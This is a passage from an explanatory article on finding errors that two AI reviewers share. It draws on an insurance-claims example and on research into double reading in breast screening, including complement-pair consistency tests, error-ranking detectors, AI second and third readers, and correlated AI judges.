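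An insurer that can't review every dispute has a harder choice, because moving 200 reviews from disputes to audits leaves about 75 more errors uncorrected. That may well be too many to accept on every batch of claims, but it may be reasonable once a quarter, since without any audits the insurer would have no evidence about most of its errors.

### Asking about the opposite claim

Some shared errors can be found without a reviewer, because both systems contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues pair each statement with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair the statement that 61 is smaller than 72 with the statement that 61 is larger than 72. Each model judges the two statements separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is false.

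In their worked example, two models judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true statement. Without an answer key, the test can establish only those six shared errors, so it shows that the rate of false agreement is at least 6%. The actual rate is 10%.

The remaining four errors go undetected because they are consistent. If "smaller" is true but both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", the pattern of one acceptance and one rejection is the same as for a right answer. The same outputs would be correct if "larger" were true. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further analysis of unlabelled answers can raise the minimum without an added assumption. There is also a maximum, the share of pairs in which both models accept the same statement, but it is too high to be useful. For the models' own yes/no answers,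 its median was 71% to 94%, depending on the dataset.

The test's success depends heavily on the kind of mistake a system makes. At first it certified 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the models' answers, largely because the models tended to say yes to everything. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for that tendency, it certified 30% to 78%. On three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and the test could certify only 2% to 11% as false. A system that has learned to answer opposites consistently will rarely contradict itself, so its certified minimum will be close to zero however often it is wrong.

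An insurer could ask both systems whether the policy covers a claim and, in a separate session, whether the policy excludes it. If both systems answer yes to both questions, a human should read the claim. Paying the claim may still be right, because the contradiction does not show which answer was wrong. The insurer must word the questions so that the correct answer to exactly one of them is yes. Asking whether the pipe burst suddenly and whether it leaked for months would not work, because if it leaked for a week, the correct answer to both is no.

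### Ranking the agreed cases by risk

The insurer could find more errors per audit if it knew which agreed claims were most likely to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector for this, a simple classifier that uses both models' internal activity to rank the statements both accept. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false statement above a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

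When they trained and tested the detector on the same dataset, its average AUROC was 0.82 with mass-mean probes, the simpler of their two kinds of classifier. In the top tenth of its ranking, 31% to 48% of the statements were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of statements picked at random. A reviewer with limited time would find several times as many errors by starting at the top of the ranking.

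The detector's AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66 on datasets absent from its training, and the drop varied widely by dataset. The detector still worked well on film reviews, but on popular misconceptions 40% of the tenth it ranked highest were false, hardly better than the 36% in a random selection. With mass-mean probes, the ranking was worse than guessing in about one test in six. A detector that an insurer trained on burst pipes may therefore not work on storm damage.

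Two further results suggest that the detector did not pick up any special sign of shared error. A detector with access to only the better of the two models did just as well. Ordinary classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones, without any examples of false agreement, ranked the statements better than the detector, with an AUROC of 0.90. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a stronger reader is the best way to find a weaker reader's shared errors. An insurer with such a reader should probably have used it as one of its two systems.

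Another method needs no labelled examples of shared errors. It ranks each agreed statement by how close either model's classifier came to giving the other answer. The ranking scored 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the kind of classifier. With mass-mean probes, 23% of the statements in the top tenth were false, compared with 10% overall. If the insurer got the same improvement, its 348 audits would find about 29 errors instead of 13. However, the insurer would need access to the models' internal activity, which vendors of closed models usually don't provide. Confidence scores that the systems report themselves may be less informative.

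A ranking also puts mistakes that both systems make confidently at the bottom, where nobody reviews them. The insurer should therefore keep part of its audit random. If it splits the 348 reviews evenly between top-ranked and random cases, it will find about 21 errors and can still estimate how many remain, although less precisely.

### Two readers in breast screening

Later events sometimes reveal the right answer. If a homeowner's new floor is wet again within six months, the insurer learns something about the original claim without auditing it. Breast screening programmes have collected this kind of evidence for decades. In many European programmes, two radiologists separately read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and cases on which they differ go to a consensus meeting or an arbitrator. If both find nothing, the woman waits until her next screening. A cancer that appears before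 then is called an interval cancer, and both readers missed some of these cancers.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norway's programme for two years after a screening. In that programme, a meeting discusses any case that either of the two readers finds suspicious, including those that both do. The screening found 3,024 cancers. For 697 of these (23%), only one reader had flagged the case, so a single reader would have missed half of the 697 on average.

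Another 911 women developed interval cancers. Both readers had cleared 735 of them (81%), the consensus meeting had dismissed the suspicions about 117, and the other 59 had gone through further tests that found no cancer. More disputes between the readers would not have helped the 117, whose cases, unlike those of the 735, had already had a second discussion.

The readers disagreed on about 35,800 women, and screening found a cancer in one in 51 of them. Both readers cleared about 437,100 women, of whom one in 595 had an interval cancer. A disputed mammogram was therefore nearly 12 times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis, which is coincidentally close to the insurer's ratio of 11. But the agreed negatives were so numerous that they contained slightly more cancers in total than the disputed cases.

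Women whose suspected cancer was dismissed at a consensus meeting still had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women whom both readers had cleared. By analogy, an insurer could give extra attention to disputed claims that its adjusters decided to pay, for example by checking them again after a few months.

Interval cancers are an imperfect count of joint misses, because some tumours grow quickly and were not there at the screening, and others do not show up on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31%). Martiniussen and colleagues cite 20% to 25% from earlier reviews. By these figures, the Norwegian readers jointly missed something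 visible in roughly 150 to 230 of the 735 women. The true number could be lower, because radiologists who know that a woman developed cancer may notice signs that nobody could reasonably have acted on at the time.

The count can also be too low, because a missed cancer may grow slowly enough to go unnoticed until the next screening. In Norway, the next screening round found 1,650 cancers in women whom both readers had cleared two years before. Someone would have to go back to the old images to learn how many of these were visible earlier.

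An insurer that waits for outcomes will rarely learn that it wrongly paid a claim, because the homeowner has no reason to report the error, whereas a missed tumour eventually causes symptoms. Later outcomes will therefore expose mainly wrongful refusals, and the insurer still needs random audits to find wrongful payments.

### AI as one of the readers

When an AI system replaces one of two radiologists, the two readers differ more from each other than two radiologists do. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. It flagged 25% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but marked the precise location of only 58% of the ones it flagged. In a simulation, a human and the AI together found 231 cancers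 that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had found.

Specialists did not arbitrate the simulated disagreements, and arbitration removes much of this gain. In the study by Warren and colleagues, in which specialists did arbitrate, the human and AI caught 1.2 percentage points more of the cancers than the two humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main benefit was a lower workload. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the number of arbitrations rose by 142%, but the AI replaced half the ordinary readings. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time fell by 36%.

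Trials in working screening programmes have also had good results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that in the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The trial also tested the AI as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a high AI score sent a mammogram to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. This directly checked agreed negatives, and three readers did better than the usual two.

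In MASAI, the largest randomised trial, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram based on its estimate of risk, not on whether two readers disagreed. It also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 Swedish women from the trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

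| MASAI results | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial established that screening with AI was not appreciably worse on interval cancers, but the 12% reduction could be due to chance. The improvement in the share of cancers found is more convincing, though part of it could come from slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. The same doubt applies to the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women, which found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Interval cancers better measure what the readers jointly missed, and roughly 80 women in MASAI's AI group still developed one.

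A pair's record can also change when the images do. Kelly and colleagues set their AI's threshold using mammograms from about 2016, then ran it at two services in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. It flagged 11% and 12% of women, whereas the first human readers flagged 4% and 5%. After about two weeks, they compared these shares with their targets and reset the threshold. An insurer should likewise track how often each system pays or refuses claims. If one system began to pay more claims, the two would probably disagree less often, and a manager who watched only the disagreements might see nothing wrong.

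### A third reviewer with different evidence

If an insurer adds a third model to check its agreed claims, that model is likely to make many of the same mistakes as the first two. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, no number of judges with that correlation could provide more evidence than 4.8 independent ones.

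Choosing a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with Jev, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when they had more time to reason. The paper's possible explanations include similar training, an overly literal reading of the instructions, and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. In the last case, every model would fail because it lacked the same information.

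Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse when a further check is worth having. After a reviewer agrees with an answer, the odds that the answer is wrong change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreeing with a wrong answer ÷ chance of agreeing with a right one)

If a reviewer shares the bias that produced a wrong answer, it may be just as likely to agree with that answer as with a right one. The fraction is then 1, and further agreements don't change the odds that the answer is right. Yang and colleagues prove that a method which treats such agreements as independent can assign a probability close to 1 to a wrong answer. Their own method allows for two explanations of the agreement: the answer is right, or the reviewers share a bias. When another inspection would not help distinguish between them, the method switches to a new label or an arbitrator.

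In simulations where shared bias made inspections unreliable, this method reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65% compared with one that tracks correctness and bias separately. The reduction is modest, and the method requires knowing how biased each reviewer is, which the insurer could learn only from audits. The reasoning about evidence is still useful if the insurer can't apply the method.

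Suppose most of the insurer's 324 false agreements involve slow leaks that the files do not reveal. A third model that reads the same files agrees with 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. A system that receives the home's water-meter readings, where a slow leak shows up as months of higher use, also agrees with 95% of the right answers but with only 20% of the wrong ones.

| Third reviewer | Wrong claims flagged | Right claims flagged | Error rate among claims that still pass |
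|---|---|---|---|
| Another model, same files | 32 | 426 | 3.5% |
| System with meter readings | 259 | 426 | 0.8% |

These percentages are invented, but breast screening offers a real comparison. Even the best reader cannot find a tumour that leaves no sign on a mammogram. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can detect some of these tumours because it produces a different kind of image. The Dutch DENSE trial offered MRI after a negative screening to women with very dense breast tissue, which can hide tumours on a mammogram. According to *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, women who had the scan developed over 80% fewer interval cancers than those who did not. Women who accept a scan may differ from those who decline, and the reduction among all the women invited was about 50%.

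MRI is too expensive to offer to everyone, so programmes have to choose whom to scan. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used an AI system to select, from women in Stockholm with negative mammograms, the 6.9% at highest risk of an undetected cancer. The system combined a woman's underlying risk, suspicious signs in the image and the chance that her tissue was hiding a tumour. Of the 559 women who had an MRI, 36 had cancer. That is 64 per 1,000 scans, almost four times the 16.5 per 1,000 in the DENSE trial, which selected women by breast density alone. Another 59 women had further examinations because of their scans but had not been diagnosed with cancer by the time of the report.

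Part of the AI's job was to recognise mammograms on which a cancer would be hard to see, and another test then looked for the cancer. An insurer could select agreed claims similarly, by estimating how likely the file was to reveal a slow leak if there had been one. A claim with a single blurred photograph and a one-line invoice would rank high for review even if both systems were confident. For such claims, the insurer could request the meter readings or send someone to look under the floor. If both systems had misread an exclusion in the policy, meter readings would not help, but a reviewer who knows how courts have interpreted the wording could.
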